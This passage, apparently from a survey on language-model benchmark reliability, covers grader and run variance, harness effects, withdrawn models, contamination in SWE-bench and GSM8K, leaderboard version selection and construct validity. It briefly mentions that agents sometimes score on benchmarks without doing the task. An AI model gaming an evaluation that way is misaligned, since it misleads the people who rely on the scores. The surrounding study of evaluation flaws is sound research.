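LiveMCPBench uses a language model to grade agents' work. For each task, the default software asks a model to list key points from the task description, then to judge the agent's work against that list. The model writes a new list each time, so it may grade the same work by different criteria in two runs. The benchmark includes steps written by people, but the software uses them only if the model fails to produce a list. The default grader is also weaker than the one the benchmark's creators recommend.

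Vaghasiya and colleagues repeated the whole process each time, so their 5.4 points mix the agent's variation with the grader's. To separate them, researchers have to save the agent's work and grade the same work repeatedly. Write σ_A² for the variance that comes from the agent and σ_G² for the variance of a single grading. If the agent does m runs and the grader marks each one g times, the variance of the average score is

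(σ_A² + σ_G²/g) / m.

Grading the same answers more times reduces only the variance from grading. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the variance from the models' answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from grading. If the ratio is 2, unlimited regrading lowers the standard deviation by only 18%, while running the agent a second time lowers it by 29%. That benchmark uses a panel of three strong graders that mostly agree, so grading may account for more of the variation in LiveMCPBench. When most of the variation comes from the agent, a few borderline tasks can cause most of it. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of a coding benchmark in which 15 of 32 test cases always passed a formal check, one always failed, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

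Changing the model that grades a benchmark's answers can shift the score more than running the same grader again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in single marks to noise on the same question. Such noise partly cancels in an average over many questions, but a consistent difference between graders does not. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, marks varied two to four times as much between three graders as between ten repeats with one grader. On one measure, Mistral Large 3 gave an average mark of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823.

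A fixed scoring program avoids this variation but can make the same mistake every time. In one task from the benchmark τ²-Bench, a user cancelled two flight bookings and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the program failed it for leaving out "1628", a total that included cancelled flights. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 tasks from four benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). Disagreement was worst on LiveMCPBench, at 29 of 95 tasks.

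### How many runs does a 3-point difference take?

Suppose one model is truly 3 points better than another on LiveMCPBench, and the scores of both vary between runs as much as those of the model Vaghasiya and colleagues tested, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each model is run n times, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is 5.4 × √(2/n) points. With one run each, that is 7.6 points, and the weaker model scores higher about 35% of the time.

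Researchers usually want a test at the 5% significance level that has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The first requirement puts the threshold at 1.96 standard errors. The second requires the true difference to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, 2.8 in all. Setting 3 = 2.8 × 5.4 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2 × (2.8 × 5.4 / 3)² ≈ 51 runs per model.

For two models, this comes to 9,690 task attempts. Using the same tasks for both models does not reduce the number, because the 5.4 points already exclude differences between tasks. The result would also apply only to these 95 tasks, and a new set might give a different result.

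Larger benchmarks need fewer runs. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points, so the same formula gives four runs per model, or 4,000 attempts in total.

A company that wants the best agent for one job has to compare agents on a single task, where results can be very noisy. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Quality typically varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six pairings. When they compared agents on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that ranking the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Reinforcement learning has broadly the same problem with random seeds.

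### Withdrawn graders and withdrawn models

Running a benchmark more times does not help once a company has withdrawn the model. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) tried to reproduce three benchmarks that use language models to grade replies to people seeking mental-health support. They could not fully reproduce MentalChat16K because its two graders, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.0, were no longer available.

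GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, newer models from the same companies as the original graders, both gave the same replies lower marks on nearly every measure. The largest drops were in empathy, active listening and holistic understanding, while marks for safety changed less. Comparing a new chatbot's marks from these models with the published ones would therefore make the chatbot look worse than it is.

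The results of the other two benchmarks were reproduced more closely. Most of the new CounselBench scores were within 0.05 of the originals. MentalBench gave nearly identical results when its original grader, GPT-4o, graded the same models. But three of the open models that MentalBench tests behaved differently than before, and some of their scores changed by more than a point. Sprigler and colleagues asked the benchmark's creators where they had obtained these models and got no reply.

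Rankings were more reproducible than scores, as they were for image classifiers. Sprigler and colleagues graded each benchmark's replies with all three benchmarks' graders and criteria. All three gradings ranked CounselBench's four sources of replies in the same order. For the other two benchmarks, most changes were swaps between adjacent places in the ranking.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) revisits an experiment in which eight open models each listed the rules and conditions in a prompt several times. Sarkar ranked the models by how consistently they produced the same list, and finished the measurements on 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service used to run the models no longer offered four of the eight, or six others that the study mentioned. A group with enough hardware could run its own copies of the open models, but it could not check them against the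 versions withdrawn from the service.

Sarkar had saved 293 raw answers, so the analysis could be rechecked. When Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts, the least consistent model stayed last 99% of the time, but the top two each kept their place only 68% of the time. A different, equally reasonable rule for combining repeated measurements changed the results of four of the eight models.

Sarkar also retracted an earlier conclusion that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. The testing software had recorded any answer that took more than 60 seconds as a failed connection. This probably made the models seem inaccessible, but Sarkar could not confirm it because they had been withdrawn too.

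### Changing only the harness

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding program. But Liu and Han point out that most comparisons of this kind use one run per harness, so nobody knows how much of the gap would have appeared from rerunning the same harness.

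They therefore ran seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. Claude Code gives it many tools and about 16,600 tokens. The third, OpenCode, is in between. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they counted how many tasks went from pass to fail or the reverse:

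| What changed between two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

On 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models. In one run on these tasks, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference, but over two runs the gap shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

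Some combinations of model and harness did show large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, probably because it stops when a reply reaches the length limit, while Claude Code prompts the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. The gap for Claude Opus 4.5 may be another such effect, or it may be partly chance. Either way, a harness effect measured with one model is a poor guide to the effect with another.

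*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found much the same with three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variance in success, the harness 0.3%, and the task 32%. In both studies the harness had a larger effect on cost. For one of Liu and Han's models, the same work cost three to four times as much in one harness as in another.

### What shared harnesses have and have not fixed

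For tests with fixed answers, packages such as Eval Harness and Lighteval run many benchmarks through common code, so groups no longer need to write their own prompts and scoring. Results from different packages can still disagree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapted 14 benchmarks from HELM, another shared framework, and compared the resulting scores with HELM's for three models. On ten benchmarks the model rankings were fairly similar, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order. On the other four the average was 0.25, mainly because models had not given their answers in the required format. Three models are too few for precise correlations, but the models' answers clearly show the cause of the disagreement.

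Benchmarks that use a model as grader have only recently had similar shared software. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) combines four of these benchmarks in one package. Users can choose an open-weight grader and keep a copy, and the package records the settings and software versions of each run. This protects a benchmark from what happened to MentalChat16K. But because the package uses its own grading prompt, its scores are not comparable with those on the original leaderboards.

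Reproducing a score does not show that the grader is right. Lushtaku and colleagues measured graders' agreement with people's preferences on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best open grader matched the best closed one at about half the cost, but both scored only 0.17. The researchers reached only 0.2 when they marked 200 examples themselves, so much of the disagreement probably arises because the questions are matters of taste.

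Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, addressed differences between the computers used to run it. Its developers ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, memory and processing power, then set limits that would not affect the results. Agents now run out of time less often than in version 3.0. A small mismatch still spoiled 13 attempts in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, where two harnesses gave agents a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used.

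Shared software can record the name of a hosted model but cannot preserve the model itself. Sarkar therefore recommends that researchers date every measurement and publish the model's raw answers, so that others can at least check the analysis once the model is no longer available.

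## Do language models learn the benchmark instead of the skill?

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can make a benchmark score misleading even when the score is replicable. Suppose a language model can solve 60% of the problems on a benchmark, and the answers to a random quarter of them were in its training data. It gets that quarter right from memory and solves 60% of the rest, so it scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70%. A second model that can solve 65% and has seen no answers scores 65%. Any group that runs both models in the same harness will get the same scores and wrongly rank the first model higher.

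Contamination, unlike adaptive overfitting, doesn't require feedback from a leaderboard, because a model may have trained on every answer before its developer submits anything. The guarantees from Hoeffding's inequality and the Ladder require test items that are independent of whatever the developer starts with, and contamination violates that condition. The stable ImageNet rankings also offer little reassurance about language models, which learn from web text, where people have copied, discussed and solved the best-known benchmarks for years.

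Developers can delete training passages that match test questions word for word, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that paraphrased questions get past such filters and that models can also learn answers from training sets derived from a benchmark. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues that interpreting an evaluation correctly requires knowing how much of the test data the model trained on. Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of overlap.

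### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems that many of the reproducibility studies used, is the best-documented case. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes all of a set of tests it is not shown. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

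The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and had many faulty problems. Some tests rejected correct fixes, some issues were too vague, and some tests failed for unrelated reasons such as the operating system. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each one, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Companies soon reported scores on it whenever they released a leading model.

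By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were to blame for the remaining failures. It picked out the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each. A further team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

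- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%).** In one problem the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails.
- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%).** One issue describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- **Other flaws (5.1%).**

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model had trouble with. The audit found errors in about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all the faulty problems could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

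The faulty problems also helped expose contamination, because a model that passes an unfair test may be using information that the issue does not mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework, had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

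OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the official solution and 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of the issue for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced the new code and its line numbers from a problem's ID alone.

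The models had clearly seen some of the problems and solutions, but OpenAI did not publish how many, so nobody can calculate how far the scores were inflated. OpenAI also gave no figures for its finding that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. Some of what the models remembered is ordinary professional knowledge, since a programmer who follows Django would also recognise `edit_only`. But that programmer would have an unfair advantage too, because the problem dates from before the parameter existed.

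In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases there, and no model had recited a complete fix. The recommendation lasted five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. AI agents working with a human reviewer counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. A model that failed all of them could score at most 66% to 73%, depending on the count, but the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must have passed some broken tasks. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. On others the models may have guessed well or remembered the fix, and the published figures do not separate these explanations.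 Agents also sometimes score without doing the task.

Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the announcements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both carry notes about possible memorisation next to their SWE-bench Pro scores. Ganhotra also cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, which found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most like their training data and on those least like it. Problems with many near-copies on the web may also be easier, so memorisation need not explain the whole gap.

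### New versions of school mathematics

Researchers can estimate how much of a model's score comes from familiarity with the questions by writing new ones of the same kind and testing the model on them, as Recht and colleagues did with images. In 2024, two teams did this with GSM8K, a set of school math word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The models they tested are now obsolete, and school arithmetic no longer distinguishes the leading models.

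Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, from people who wrote them without help from language models. They matched the new problems to the old ones by the number of steps in the solutions and by the size of the answers, since language models do worse with large numbers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were probably no harder.

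The models whose scores fell most did about 8 points worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k, while the Gemini, GPT and Claude models did about as well on both. By contrast, every classifier lost accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test, and their ranking barely changed. Uneven drops are worse for a benchmark because they mean the old scores favoured some developers over others.

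The leading models may have held up because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because they could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The second explanation also fits the arithmetic, because memorised answers add less to the score of a model that can already solve most of the problems. In the example at the start of this section, memorising a quarter of the answers added 10 points to the score of a model that could solve 60% of the problems, but it would add only 1.25 points for a model that could solve 95%.

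Zhang and colleagues also tested for memorization by calculating the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions, since a model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The Llema models had no real drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. Contamination was therefore probably only part of the cause. Developers may also have collected training problems that resembled the benchmark, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it (adaptive overfitting). Even the models with large drops had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

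In *GSM-Symbolic*, a study mostly by researchers at Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. One GSM8K question is how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week. The answer is 624. A template could change James to Maria, 3 pages to 5 and 2 friends to 4, which gives 2,080 by the same reasoning. The researchers generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models.

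A harder test adds a statement that sounds relevant but is not. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
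|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in GSM8K problems lowered many models' scores by several points, but the scores of GPT-4o, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B barely changed. Adding an irrelevant statement lowered every model's score. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models had partly memorised GSM8K and were imitating familiar solutions instead of reasoning.

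In the blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova and colleagues soon questioned whether the smaller drops were statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared each model's 50 new scores with its one score on the original questions as though that score were exact, but it is uncertain too. With 100 questions, Phi-3 mini's 85% has a standard error of 3.6 points, so its 4.3-point drop could easily be chance. Under the test that Ivanova and colleagues prefer, the results are not significant. That test may understate the significance of the drops, because it treats the two sets of questions as unrelated although each new question is a copy of an old one.

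Mirzadeh and colleagues accept the result but reject the assumptions behind it. They argue that someone who understands a question gets every version of it right, so a model that gets some versions wrong has a weakness, whatever its average score. This is a reasonable argument about consistency, but it isn't evidence of contamination, because a model that had never seen GSM8K could be just as inconsistent.

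The new questions also had slightly larger numbers, with more three-digit answers. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. If a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, that difference would account for about 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

The large drops from irrelevant statements have not held up well either. Apple did not release those questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new statements for 945 questions. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed drops similar to the original ones. But when GPT-5.5 checked the statements, it judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. For example, a discount on orders of 50 or more does not affect a smaller order, but the total arguably changes if a referee later reclassifies three of a basketball player's 3-point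 baskets as 2-pointers. On the 117 questions with truly irrelevant statements, the models' accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was clearly different from zero.

GPT-4o was the version current in 2024, so its better result came from the questions rather than progress in AI. This suggests that ambiguous wording caused much of the original drop. The sample is small, though, and the sorting was unreliable. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the statements and a second model kept 36%, although the drop also disappeared on the second model's selection.

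### Publishing the best of many versions

A benchmark with new questions every day should be safe from memorisation. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores. If model A is d points ahead of model B, it should win a share

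1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests, so a lead of 100 points means about 64% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million Chatbot Arena contests and 243 models. It found that the site let some companies test several unnamed versions of a model at once and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The study found no unnamed versions from academic laboratories.

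Picking the highest score inflates a ranking because every score contains some luck. If β̂₁ to β̂_N are the measured scores of N versions, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ] for any single version k,

even if all the versions are equally good. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the best of two identical versions scores 0.56σ too high on average, the best of ten 1.54σ, and the best of 27 about 2σ. Singh and colleagues' own entries had 95% intervals of roughly ±20 points, which makes σ about 10. A company that submitted one model 27 times under different names could therefore expect a top score about 20 points too high.

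They tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a model called Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Chance could easily produce that gap, but a company that could choose would publish the 1,069. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality, and publishing the better version would be fair to that extent. Their simulations of versions that differ in quality suggest larger gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

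Private testing also gives companies data, since each contest supplies another visitor's question. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of the site's data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the site's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. A developer can thus learn what a leaderboard's voters like without knowing the questions in advance.

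Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They accept that companies have good reasons to test unreleased models privately, but want a limit on the number of these tests and every score published. The organisers promised in a December 2024 policy to keep the sampling rate, the share of each day's contests in which a model appears, consistent. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues still found maximum daily rates that ranged from 3.3% for the start-up Reka to 34% for Google and OpenAI.

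### Giving every model the same practice

Developers also prepare their models for benchmarks without breaking any rule, by adding questions and answers to the training text or choosing the mixture of training data that leads to the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They give every model the same extra training on similar material before the test, so that no model has an advantage from practice, rather than proposing to forbid such preparation.

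They tested 56 open models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted

A = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN,

where A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, C is the amount of computing used in training, and c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ measures the newer models' lead at equal computing. They then trained each model further on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU, or 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The table gives the leads in percentage points.

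| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over the same models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead disappeared. The last two rows check the method. Practice gave the older models an artificial lead about as large as the newer models' real one, and further practice for all the models removed the artificial lead.

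Another experiment suggests that the newer models had learned a format more than particular answers. The standard method for ARC and HellaSwag, two other question sets, scores a model by which answer it gives the highest probability, and the newer models had no lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options in the style of MMLU, the newer models had a large lead on the same questions. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that benchmarks meant to test similar skills, which often rank models differently, agree more closely when all models get the same practice before testing.

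Benchmark results depend on what the models practise on. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four mathematics collections, and its score on a set of 500 problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Some benchmarks have no suitable practice material. Their alternative uses the benchmark's own questions without the answers. The model first practises on a single solved question, then answers each of the others many times and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one. The choice of solved question changed scores by less than a point.

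Wang and Heckel used this method to compare a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other groups had trained further to reason better. Those versions led by an average of 27 points in the published scores, but the lead almost vanished after all the models received the same training on the test questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model, kept its lead. Training on the test questions could itself cause overfitting, so Wang and Heckel also trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

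Both methods change the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply them to a closed model unless the company sells further training as a service. Even then, the company would control the training, and nobody outside could confirm that two rivals' models had received equal practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 600 million tokens of mathematics practice per model, which a laboratory can manage on its own computers but may find expensive to buy. The companies could run the procedure themselves or let an independent evaluator do so, but a company whose model leads because it is well prepared for the benchmark has little reason to agree.

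Customers may not want the adjusted ranking either, because they use a closed model as the company sells it and benefit if its developer has already trained it well on their kind of task. Equal practice is more useful for comparing developers' general training methods. But it doesn't remove memorised answers. A model that can recite the official fix for a Django bug will still be able to after practising on other bugs, so equal practice would not have solved this problem in SWE-bench Verified.

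## What does a benchmark score show about ability on other tasks?

Even if every group that tests a language model gets the same benchmark score, and the model has never seen the questions, the score may not support the claims people make from it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability people say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly and have to infer them from test answers.

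### A bias test that rewards reasoning

BBQ is a multiple-choice benchmark for social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong: John, Maria or "not answerable". The correct answer is "not answerable" because the passage gives no information about strength. A program compares each answer with a fixed key, so a model that always picks the same options gets the same accuracy every time.

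Developers of commercial models often report accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, as their only measure of bias, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Some BBQ questions can't be answered from the passage provided. A model may still answer "John" to one of these because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. A model that reasons well will answer that the passage doesn't say, and so will score highly even if it favours men when ranking job applicants. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased, even when other groups reproduce it.

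The same study checked this suspicion by ranking 53 models on 48 benchmarks. BBQ accuracy ranked the models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks, the opposite of what one would expect if it measured bias. Its average correlation was 0.15 higher with the reasoning benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the bias benchmarks often disagree with one another and the analysis does not separate reasoning from a general ability that helps on every test.

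Scoring format also affected the rankings. Benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice or marking by a language model, tended to rank models alike. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as claiming to measure the same ability. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, so a high "reasoning" score may show little about reasoning in particular.

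### Claims in 445 benchmark papers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Twenty-nine expert reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, how it measured this and what evidence the paper gave.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it wanted to measure | 78.2% |
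| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the papers, 84% used no statistical methods to show whether a lead in scores could be due to chance. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Claims about broad abilities were the most likely to go beyond the evidence. Nearly half of the papers that defined what they measured chose something with no agreed definition, such as "harmlessness". Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but say that its link to logical reasoning in general needs more explanation. A good score on AIME, a mathematics contest that many benchmarks reuse, does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers, because contestants may not use calculators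 and the organisers therefore choose numbers that are easy to work with.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues did not count how many papers made claims that their evidence could not support, and they left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

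### The assumptions between a score and a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that validity belongs to what people infer from a score and not to the benchmark itself. They write the inference as

M(F) ∧ A → I.

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the added assumptions, and I for the conclusion. The symbols mean that the scores *and* the assumptions together imply the conclusion. Anyone who draws a conclusion should therefore state it precisely, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion if some of them fail. A stronger conclusion usually needs more assumptions:

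| Conclusion | Assumptions it adds |
|---|---|
| The model would do as well on new items from the same source | The test items are independent of the model, come from one distribution and are numerous enough |
| It would do as well on related benchmarks | Performance holds up across related datasets and metrics |
| It is this good at the task in general, such as classifying images | The benchmark covers the essential parts of the task, and its metric reflects success at it |
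| It would be this useful in practice | The metric reflects the costs of mistakes, and the test resembles the real application |
| No model could do much better | Researchers have tried sufficiently different models and measured every relevant input |

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that an ImageNet error rate does not estimate the error rate on image classification in general. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 120 breeds of dog, about a fifth of its images have several plausible labels, and accuracy falls sharply on slightly different pictures. A higher rank on ImageNet still supports the weaker claim that a method is better at classifying images, which fits Hardt's view that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

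The last two rows of the table matter outside computer science. GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather, beat a leading physics-based system on several measures in the WeatherBench benchmark. But its longer-range forecasts are often too smooth, and the usual metrics penalise models too little for missing rare events such as storms, so an energy company cannot tell from the scores alone which system to use. In the Fragile Families Challenge, every model predicted young people's life outcomes poorly, and some researchers wondered whether such outcomes are unpredictable. To conclude that they are, researchers would have to rule out a small sample and missing information about the families as explanations for the poor predictions.

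The framework makes disagreements easier to locate but does not settle them, because people can still dispute whether an assumption holds. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of 16 networks to claim that ImageNet ranks carry over almost perfectly to other image tasks. But the correlation they quote from it is 0.55, rising to 0.86 for large datasets, so the claim is too strong for smaller datasets.

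### Whether progress carries over

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) collects evidence from 107 survey papers across machine learning and divides evaluation failures into two groups. Failures of *internal validity*, such as a badly tuned rival method or an overused test set, make the result wrong even for the benchmark itself. In failures of *external validity*, the result holds for the benchmark, but progress on it does not carry over to other problems.

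One method's lead on a benchmark can carry over to another dataset even when progress in general does not. ResNet, a neural network design, beat the older VGG on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so its lead carried over. Progress in general carries over only if methods that do better on one dataset usually do better on the other. In some cases, scores on the second dataset rise with scores on the first and then level off, and in others the two sets of scores are unrelated.

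One study trained networks on ImageNet and then on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Training on ImageNet first helped, but networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to do better on the X-rays, so a researcher would have gained little by choosing among them by ImageNet rank. This limits the conclusion about image classification to everyday photographs.

Sometimes a model succeeds on a benchmark without doing the intended task. Classifiers trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had partly learned to recognise chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20% on clinically relevant groups of patients. The original test images also included drains, so a second group could have reproduced the high score without noticing the problem.

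Liao and colleagues looked for published failures, so their survey shows what can go wrong but not how often. They also found that, in a random sample of 103 papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2021, more than 65% used three datasets or fewer to test their methods.

### Combined rankings and the weak fourth model

Testing on more tasks gives better evidence of general ability, but someone then has to combine the results. Suppose a leaderboard rescales each task so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages the tasks. In this invented example, model D joins after the others:

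| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average without D | Average with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 76 | **0.77** | 0.88 |
| B | 85 | 80 | 80 | 0.67 | **0.97** |
| C | 86 | 60 | 60 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 40 | – | 0.00 |

Adding D moves the overall lead from A to B, although neither A nor B has changed and D scores worst on every task. Without D, Task 1 scores range from 85 to 90, so A's 5-point lead over B becomes a full point after rescaling. Adding D widens the range to 50 points, which reduces the same lead to 0.1.

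Organisers can avoid this by rescaling against fixed reference points, as Agentick does with its random agent and oracle. They could also average the raw scores, which would put B first with or without D, but a task whose scores vary widely can then dominate the average.

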